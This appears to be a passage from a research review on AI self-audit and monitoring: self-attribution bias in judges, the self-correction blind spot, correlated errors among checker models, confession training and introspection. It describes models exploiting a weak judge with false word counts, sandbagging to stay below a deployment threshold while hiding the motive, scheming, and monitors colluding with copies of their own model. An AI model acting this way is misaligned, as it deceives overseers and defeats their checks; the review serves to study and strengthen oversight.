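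A model may recognise its own text without knowing that it does. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' turns and asked the models whether someone had done so. When the inserted text went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, for example by favouring blockbuster games over indie games, the model detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how it was inserted. The model often went back to its usual preference without reporting anything odd. Changes in style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, and conflicts with their preferences mainly affected whether they went along with it.

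Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim they had written a coding transcript if the attempt had succeeded. If leniency depended on such claims, placing a patch in the judge's own turn should have raised the ratings of failing patches the least, but in Khullar and colleagues' experiment it raised them the most. This suggests that the cause of a judge's leniency is separate from its answer when asked whether it wrote something, though the evidence isn't conclusive because the two studies used different models.

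Recognition and commitment may well work together, since a model can only be committed to work that it treats as its own. A useful test would leave a model's patch in its own turn and tell it, falsely, that another model wrote the patch. The same false statement removed the bias in Kumaran and colleagues' city questions. Khullar and colleagues tested false and true statements about a model's own patches only in a fresh context, where there was little bias to remove.

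Some researchers worry that copies of a model with hidden goals might cover for one another, with the monitor deliberately passing the agent's bad actions. Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency in models that very probably had no such plan. A monitor that is easy on its own model's actions is therefore weak evidence of a conspiracy, and ruling out hidden goals wouldn't show that the monitor is reliable.

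### Moving the work to a fresh context

To remedy this, Khullar and colleagues propose a fresh context, which Anthropic also advises for code review. Their AUROC figures are direct evidence for that advice, at least on short coding tasks.

A small independent test of the same idea gave less clear results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, including Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts, and plant five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The last column shows F1, a standard accuracy score that combines the two columns before it.

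| Review | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session was significantly better than reviewing twice in the same session, but not significantly better than reviewing once. It produced fewer false alarms and found slightly fewer errors. Song reported a clearer advantage in the first version of the paper, then excluded one of the three single-review runs because most of its recorded findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Including that run would have made the advantage over a single review significant. Reviews in the original sessions were in Korean,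 while those in the new sessions were in English.

This is not strong evidence against moving the work. Claude planted the errors deliberately, so they weren't mistakes it had made while trying to do the work well. A model may be more lenient towards mistakes of that kind, in which case an experiment with planted errors would understate the benefit of a fresh context. A better test would use errors that the model made unintentionally, as Khullar and colleagues did for code correctness. (Uncorrected errors in a model's own reasoning are a closely related problem.)

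The number of tokens a fresh context requires depends on how much the judge needs to read. Song estimates that reviewing the finished work takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 in a typical working session, so starting again can use fewer tokens than continuing. A code reviewer can often start fresh, because the patch and the request are enough to judge whether the patch does what was requested.

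A monitor may need the whole transcript to determine whether an agent leaked a document or ignored an instruction along the way. In that case, a follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation than a question in a fresh context. As a model reads, the software stores intermediate results in a KV cache, so the model doesn't have to process the same text again for each new message. If a 50,000-token transcript is already in the cache, a 100-token question requires the model to process only 100 new tokens. In a fresh context, the model has to process about 50,100. If the monitor checks every step of a long task in a fresh context, it has to reprocess the transcript each time, unless the developer keeps a second cache for the monitor.

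Khullar and colleagues expect developers to be tempted by follow-up questions for this reason. They tested short tasks, often a single patch or action, but not long sessions or sessions in which the software had replaced earlier messages with a summary. The bias might fade once hundreds of tool results follow an agent's patch, or grow as more of the conversation depends on that patch.

Developers who keep using follow-up questions, as confession training does, can at least test them under realistic conditions by having the model produce and rate work in one conversation, then rate the same work in a fresh one. The difference between the two ratings measures the bias, even when the correct ratings are unknown. Choosing a passing score still requires knowing which pieces of work were bad, and these must include the model's own failures.

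## Finding errors in one's own reasoning and in another's

Early results on self-critique were encouraging. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. On most tasks, larger models were better at criticising their own output, even though its flaws were harder to spot, and they could use the critiques to improve their summaries. This suggested that models might get better at checking themselves as they became more capable.

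Results on reasoning were more discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The models that Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested had trouble finding a mistake in a chain of thought, but could often fix it once someone told them where it was. This is a problem for self-audits, because the auditor has to find the mistake.

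Those results come from models of 2023, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, often by rewarding them for reaching the right answer. Such models check themselves without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A phrase like this doesn't prove that the model really checked its work.

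### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't detect the error or because it doesn't check for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one example, the question is "What is 1 + 1?" and the wrong answer is "3". In the first version, the wrong answer is in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. In the second, the wrong answer follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. The model stopped without correcting the sum in the first version but corrected it in the second.

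The benchmark has three sets of problems. The easiest has 286 trivial questions like the one above. The next has 1,313 school maths problems with mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into the worked solutions. The hardest has 448 maths problems with real mistakes by language models, though not necessarily by the model under test.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

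Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with the right answer on 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57. A blind spot of 0 means the error's location made no difference, and 1 means the model never recovered from an error in its own turn.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how good a model is at correcting errors. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 0.33 on the school maths problems, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 66%. Llama 3.1 8B had the same blind spot on a set of logic puzzles, where its accuracy fell from 21% to 14%.

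The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The average accuracies were:

| Where the error was | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
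| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently able to correct most of these errors, and a single word was enough to prompt the correction.

Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none, and some were slightly better at recovering from errors in their own turn. The clearest comparison is within Qwen3, where users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning off and the error in its own turn, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

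The blind spot is related to self-attribution bias, in which a judge rates work more leniently when it appears in the judge's own turn, but Tsui's models weren't rating anything. In one version they were partway through an answer and could stop. In the other they had to reply to a question, and could solve it from scratch without paying much attention to the wrong answer beside it. Part of the 64.5% may therefore arise because nobody asked the models to check for errors. An auditor is asked to check, so its blind spot is probably smaller.

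The 89.3% figure also comes only from problems that contain an error, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers a model would abandon after "Wait".

### Why models pass over errors in their own turn

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows an author stopping to correct a mistake. Chat models learn mostly from polished answers, because people write and prefer answers without false starts. In four widely used collections of training examples, the median answer contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

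If this account is right, a model should correct itself more after training on examples that contain corrections, even if the examples are about something else. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 pieces of reasoning, over 98% of them not about maths, and the model's blind spot across the three sets fell by 76%. Most of that fall reflects better self-correction. On school maths, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 2% to 36%. The rest arose because the model got worse at correcting errors in the user's message (from 65% to 56% on the same problems), which also shrinks the measured blind spot.

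Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models by averaging the difference between their activations when an error was in their own turn and when it was in the user's. Subtracting this average difference while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own turn made the model behave somewhat as if the error had come from the user. Its accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in a different way.

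A second explanation is mathematical. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a disturbance that passes from each internal state of the model to the next. They multiply the matrices that describe these steps and take the spectral radius ρ of the product. This is the size of the product's largest eigenvalue, or roughly the factor by which the most persistent disturbance grows. They argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then never fades and distorts the state the model would need to detect it.

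On this account, measuring ρ should reveal whether a model has a blind spot before anyone tests it on errors. A word such as "Wait" should work when its relative effect on the model's internal state exceeds a threshold:

threshold = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The reported values of ρ were 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary chat models with large blind spots, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with small ones. These values fit the prediction, but the theory has serious problems.

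Petrova and Vejsiu report that "Wait" has an effect of 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 that the formula gives for ρ = 0.95. But according to their theory, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. For models that do have one, ρ is above 1 and the threshold is negative, so any word should work. They themselves call the threshold vacuous in that range. In the proof, they also first derive that the effect must be below the threshold, then conclude that it must be above it.

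According to the theory, the two locations differ because an external error enters the model as fixed text, while an internal one enters as a disturbance. But in Tsui's experiment, both were inserted as fixed text. The paper also gives 64.5% as the starting blind spot for its own experiments, but that is Tsui's average for 14 other models. The average for the four language models in the paper is about 36%.

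The two accounts disagree about what kind of training can help. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that imitating examples is not enough and that reinforcement learning is necessary, but their proof covers only examples without errors. Imitation worked with Tsui's 5,306 examples and for DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, which learned from the written reasoning of a larger one. For now, the training-data account has much better support.

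### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Some of the inserted errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, are ones that a capable model wouldn't make itself. Tsui used inserted errors to test whether a model will correct a mistake when it already has the knowledge to do so, and says the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

In a more realistic test, Tsui took errors that three small models (7 to 8 billion weights) had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of question, so they could have caught these errors in their own output but didn't. They missed the remaining 90% or so both in their own output and in the user's message.

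Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65% of the inserted school maths errors when they were in the user's message, but from only 10% of its own errors on another set of maths problems. The second set was harder, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, moving a small model's mistakes into a fresh context seems to expose only a few of them, because the model usually makes the same mistake again. Larger models may do better, but Tsui's test doesn't cover them.

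### Self-checks and outside checks of complete solutions

An auditor usually sees a finished solution. Lu and colleagues had models check complete solutions written by the models themselves, by others in the same family and by models from other families. They used 37 open models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The prompt described every solution as a student's answer, so neither an author label nor the position of the text could influence the checker.

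They measured how much a checker helps by its verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and a checker accepts 54 of the 60 right solutions and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted solutions, 73% are right, a gain of 13 points over the model's original 60%. If the checker accepts 32 of the wrong solutions instead, 63% of the accepted ones are right, and the gain is only 3 points. A developer could expect the same gain from having the model retry each problem until the checker accepts a solution.

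Gains from checking were largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions, but slightly fewer wrong solutions from other families. Training a model to reason had the same two effects.

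This could happen without favouritism. A reasoning model has already checked its work while writing it, so the errors left are mostly ones it can't detect. The same model will then find little when it checks again, while a model from another family may catch some of those errors. Lu and colleagues also suggest this explanation, although they think models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own as well.

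The design probably exaggerates the advantage of checking across families. For each checker, the researchers averaged over all solvers in the other families, many of them small. Weak models' errors are easier to spot, and their low accuracy leaves more room for improvement. These averages also don't directly show which checker is best for one particular author, which is what a developer needs to know. A separate analysis of 12 models, which is more helpful here, found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other, even when the models came from different families.

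*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checks and outside checks on the same wrong answers. Six small models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers, without knowing which model had written them. The analysis accounted for some judges being more lenient in general and some models' errors being more convincing.

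After this adjustment, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios between 2.32 and 8.53. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53.

The most likely reason is that the models misread the image the same way twice. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. Unlike the 2026 retest of self-preference, the analysis doesn't match wrong answers by content, so it can't show whether the models also favour their own answers.

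Repeating the self-check didn't help much either. Over five rounds of checking and revising, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. Between 66.9% and 96.0% ended up wrong but accepted.

Asking a narrower question did help. When a model's two attempts disagreed, the researchers had it work out which visible detail would settle the matter, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first test, this caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The full method they developed from this lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that simply had the model answer again. They tested small models on a difficult visual task, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to a large model checking text.

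### Criticising a solution and then fixing it

Users often expect a model that finds a mistake to fix it too. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) judged critiques by whether the corrected answer was right. In self-critique, six models answered maths and science questions, then criticised and corrected their own answers. In cross-critique, they criticised and corrected other models' answers to the same questions. Half of these answers were right.

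| Model | Own first answers right | After self-critique | After cross-critique (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique made five of the six models worse. They corrected few of their wrong answers and changed some right answers to wrong ones. Every model improved the other models' answers, but that doesn't prove that criticising others is easier. Cross-critique started from 50% accuracy, so a model that ignored the other solution and answered the question itself would have gained too. Four of the six models were right more often when they answered from scratch than when they corrected another model's solution.

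The exception, o1-mini, was the only model trained to reason at length. It improved by 3.3 points on average, gaining 24.0 points on college maths and 19.4 on school science questions but losing 28.0 on university-level science. Only 68.1% of its first answers to the school science questions were right, compared with at least 86% for every other model. A model this capable should have done better, so some of its mistakes may have been in the format of the answer rather than the reasoning. That would make the gain from self-critique look larger than it was.

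Turning right answers into wrong ones is less of a problem for an auditor, which can flag a suspicious step without changing the solution. But the doubts that led these models to change right answers would presumably also lead an auditor to reject correct work.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose an author and a judge each fail on 20% of problems, and the judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have failed on the problem itself. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of problems, so the judge catches four fifths of the author's errors. If they fail on exactly the same problems, the judge catches none of the errors, even though it is just as good at solving problems as in the first case.

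Real pairs of models fall between these two extremes. When both fail on 20% of problems, the share on which they fail together is:

both fail = 4% + 16% × correlation between their failures

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this correlation among 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Chen's correlations, the formula gives these results for 1,000 problems, of which the author gets 200 wrong:

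| Judge | Correlation | Author's errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently | 0 | 40 |
| Other family, hard questions | 0.38 | 101 |
| Same family, hard questions | 0.40 | 104 |
| Other family, mixed questions | 0.46 | 113 |
| Same family, mixed questions | 0.53 | 124 |
| Fails on the same problems | 1 | 200 |

A judge from another model family misses far more errors than an independent judge would, and only slightly fewer than a different model from the same family as the one that wrote the reasoning. On these figures, most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even one from the same family. A self-check does slightly better than the last row indicates, because a model that tries a problem twice sometimes succeeds the second time.

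The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because two models can fail on the same problem with different answers. A judge that solves the problem and compares answers would then reject the author's answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one public leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. If that rate applied to the mixed questions above, a judge from another family would accept about 68 of the 200 errors instead of 113. The rate was much higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

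Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. (The full measure also takes account of how confident the models are in each option.)

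Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Excluding a judge's own answers therefore doesn't remove the advantage that similar models get.

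The problem seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the mistakes of the more accurate ones were more alike, even across developers. Kim and colleagues found the same among 349 models. Both studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, but Chen's correlations suggest that failures still overlapped considerably in 2026.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did worse because the models tended to be wrong together. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger group failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. No method of choosing among these models' answers would have got those problems right, though there were only 17 of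 them and a few may have had a wrong answer key.

Repeated checks by one judge have the same problem. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and each check is independent, only 0.8% of wrong answers survive three checks. But if the judge always accepts the same 20% and always rejects the rest, 20% survive no matter how many times it checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses a more general version of this argument to show why developers need to test a judge on the author's own errors rather than on planted ones.

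### When a weaker outside judge does worse

An outside judge makes different errors from the author, but this helps only if the judge is accurate enough. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of a single judge model, and the judge underrated every model more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak judge therefore rejects much of a strong author's good work, and may still miss the author's errors.

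None of these studies compares a strong model's self-check with a weaker outsider's check of the same work, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of when each works better. Suppose again that the author fails on 20% of problems. The judge solves each problem itself, accepts the author's answer if both are right or both are wrong, and rejects it otherwise. For outside judges, assume that their failures have a correlation of 0.4 with the author's, close to Chen's figures. For the self-check, assume that the author repeats 79% of its errors, as in Jin and colleagues' medical questions, and still fails on 20% of problems overall.

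| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (share of all problems) | Right answers rejected (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The author itself | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| Outsider that fails on 20% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Outsider that fails on 30% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Outsider that fails on 40% | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| Outsider that fails on 50% | 18.0% | 32.0% |

On these assumptions, an outsider that fails twice as often as the author misses as many errors as the self-check and rejects almost six times as many right answers. An outsider weaker than that is worse on both measures. Even an equally capable outsider rejects more right answers than the self-check, so a developer who cares mainly about false alarms might reasonably prefer the self-check. The break-even point would move if the author repeated fewer of its errors, which is likely for a large reasoning model on problems it sometimes solves. It would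 also move if a much weaker judge's failures overlapped less with the author's.

The calculation also assumes that checking a solution is as hard as finding one, which is untrue for many tasks. A Sudoku, for example, takes a while to solve but moments to check. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on logic and maths problems and least on questions of fact, where a judge that lacks the answer has little to check against. A weak outsider can therefore judge a strong model's work well if the work comes with something simple to verify, such as a program with tests the judge can run.

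## Training models to confess what they did

If a model audits its own work unreliably, a developer can try to train it to do better. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the answer broke any instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the work as a proof of concept that used little computation and data by the company's standards.

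### How a confession works

The model first answers the user as usual. The software then sends a system message asking for a confession about that answer. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each one. It also lists anything it found ambiguous or had to make a judgement call about.

In one example, the user wanted a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences, as if it had counted them. In its confession, it reported that the answer had failed the word-count instruction and that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

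The model learned to confess through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and high-scoring outputs become more likely. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the confession instead of the answer 25% of the time. A separate model scored the confession on whether it covered all the instructions, assessed compliance accurately and mentioned the uncertainties. That score never affected the reward for the answer.

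### Why the rewards are separate

An invented example shows how this is meant to remove the motive to hide a fault. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and passes the tests, which earns 1 point. A confession earns another point if the judge accepts it. The judge accepts 90% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials. With linked rewards, the model also loses the point for its answer whenever the cheating is revealed.

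| Reward scheme | Average reward for admitting | Average reward for denying |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Separate | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Separating the rewards isn't enough, because honesty earns more only if the judge accepts admissions more often than denials. If it accepted 95% of denials, denying would earn 1.95 points and beat admitting. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this is unlikely, because a model that cheated can easily show how it did so, and a judge can check one named fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault.

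The researchers tested this argument by having a weaker model judge both answers and confessions on word-count tasks like the chef's letter. The judge was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to exploit this by labelling sentences with false word counts. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, until they reported nearly 100% of the failures.

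This result supports the argument, but the researchers did not run the same training without the confession reward, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement the reward caused. A judge can also easily check a wrong word count once someone points it out, but may find it harder to verify an admission about a subtle bug or a hidden motive.

### How often the model confessed

The main tests used tasks unlike those in confession training. The tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour such as making up facts, disobeying instructions, exploiting flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) and secretly pursuing another goal (scheming). On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs.

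That is a share of all runs, not just those with misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of those cases. If it misbehaved in 20%, the figure would be 22%. The model also sometimes confessed to things it hadn't done, and OpenAI attributes most errors of either kind to honest confusion.

Training seems to have made only a modest difference, because GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked. Barak and colleagues compared its confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that this was why it had failed a particular instruction, and less likely to say it was unsure. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, although one of the researchers has said that false confessions rose slightly on some tests.

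The results seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases. For an audit, though, the motive is arguably the most important part of the confession, since anyone with an answer key can see that the answers are wrong.

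Confessions may also be less informative than the chain of thought. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors one or the other, those with the confession often did worse, though adding a confession sometimes helped. The comparison was not entirely fair, because many of the tests asked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't wrongdoing that a model would confess. A confession also has a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Its main advantage is that it still works when the model writes no chain of thought.

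### Hidden faults and unnoticed faults

A model can fail to confess a fault because it is hiding the fault or because it hasn't detected it. Separate rewards address only the first problem. A model that misread an instruction while answering may misread it again while confessing, and will then honestly report that it complied.

Nearly all of the missed confessions that the researchers examined were unintentional. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The researchers later examined the model from before confession training and found no deliberate omissions there either. Since the model apparently wasn't dishonest before the training, the tests can't show that the training overcomes dishonesty.

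A researcher at Anthropic who had worked on similar methods concluded that the trained model was probably just more thorough. The OpenAI researchers accepted that this might be true but thought honesty could have improved as well. They pointed out that the judge in the tests had different instructions from the judge in training, so the model had probably not just learned what scored well with one judge.

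*Spilling the Beans* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence on deliberate lying. Li trained models to admit factual mistakes, then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models' answers revealed whether they had such an objective with an F1 score of 0.98, while the untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. However, the training also taught the models to give wrong answers that they could then admit to, and it reportedly had almost no effect without that part.

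A team at Anthropic found a smaller benefit from more general honesty training, which raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five tests. Three of the tests used models the researchers had trained to lie. The team also tried reserving a marked section of the output for honest statements, much like a confession, but this worked no better than training the model to be honest in ordinary replies.

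Two other designs change when the model reports or which weights produce the report. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving, which cut undetected successful misbehaviour by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of additional weights to produce an honest report, and the software switches them off while the model answers. Training them therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training alters the weights that produce the answers.

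### What a model might know about itself

The best argument for self-audit is that a model may have information about its own work that no outside reader could get from the transcript. Researchers call this privileged access. In a confession, the model can draw on the internal calculations it made while writing the answer, including reasoning it never wrote out. Barak and colleagues suggested that this could make confessions more accurate, but had not yet tested it.

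The usual test compares two models, A and B. Researchers record how A behaves in many situations, then train both models on those records to predict A's behaviour. If A predicts its own behaviour in new situations better than B does, it must have used something that wasn't in the records. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues introduced this test in 2024 and found that models did predict their own behaviour better.

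A might do better than B only because B is a different model. When A is asked how it would answer a question, it can answer the question and report the result, while B has to guess how A differs from B. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, other researchers have argued that models are better at predicting similar models, and that every model is most similar to itself. Those researchers found no advantage from being the same model beyond this similarity.

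Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further and tested whether models could describe what happens inside them. In one task, the model had to predict how its output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. In another, it saw a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict what would happen to its answer without the hint. These are the shares of fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

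| Predictor | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Trained Qwen clearly predicted its own answers better than Llama did. Before training, it did very badly. It said that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, when the true rate was about half. Asking the model was therefore not enough to make it use whatever privileged access it had.

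Similarity may explain much of this advantage too, because predicting the answer without the hint is easier for a model that would give the same answer itself. In a third task, models described what kind of text triggers particular patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly lower, at 74.1, even after the researchers had aligned its activations with the smaller model's. Li and colleagues also think that similar activations predict success. A close relative of the model might therefore audit it as well as the model itself could, at least on this task.

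*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict what that model would do next. They helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes another experiment that is harder to explain by similarity. Researchers trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos on behalf of 100 imaginary people, using random preferences that could not be guessed from common sense. The model could then report those preferences in a separate conversation, without seeing any of its choices. But it may have stored them as facts about itself during training, without observing how it made any particular decision. The experiment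 therefore does not address what an auditor usually wants to know, which is why a model did something on one occasion.

### Evidence against privileged access

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in the experiment closest to a confession. In *Would this change your answer?*, they looked for odd behaviour in realistic conversations and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

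They then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour. They asked the question as a follow-up in the same conversation, as in a confession, so the model could use its own earlier calculations if they helped. Training improved the predictions considerably, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outsider. The AUROC scores were within 0.03 of each other on every set of realistic conversations.

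Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on data about itself and about the other. Each model's behaviour was as predictable to the other model as to itself. Both models are small, and a larger one might be able to use information that they can't.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, gave models a wider range of questions about their own behaviour. They measured skill by comparing the model's score with that of a simple rule:

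skill = model's score − score from always giving the most typical answer

If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so a score of 0.95 shows no skill. Current models had some skill but made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading addition to a school maths problem would not change its answer, but the addition changed it in nine of ten trials.

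Training improved this skill in three model families. But Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability mattered at least as much as being the same model. However, a comparison of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did find an own-model advantage on one task.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used measurements of their past behaviour to predict how they would behave. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records had a correlation of 0.28. The models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own records than from another model's.

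*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found that models could estimate their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they could estimate another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tried to predict from internal activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, a model's own activations might still be the better predictor on questions where models disagree.

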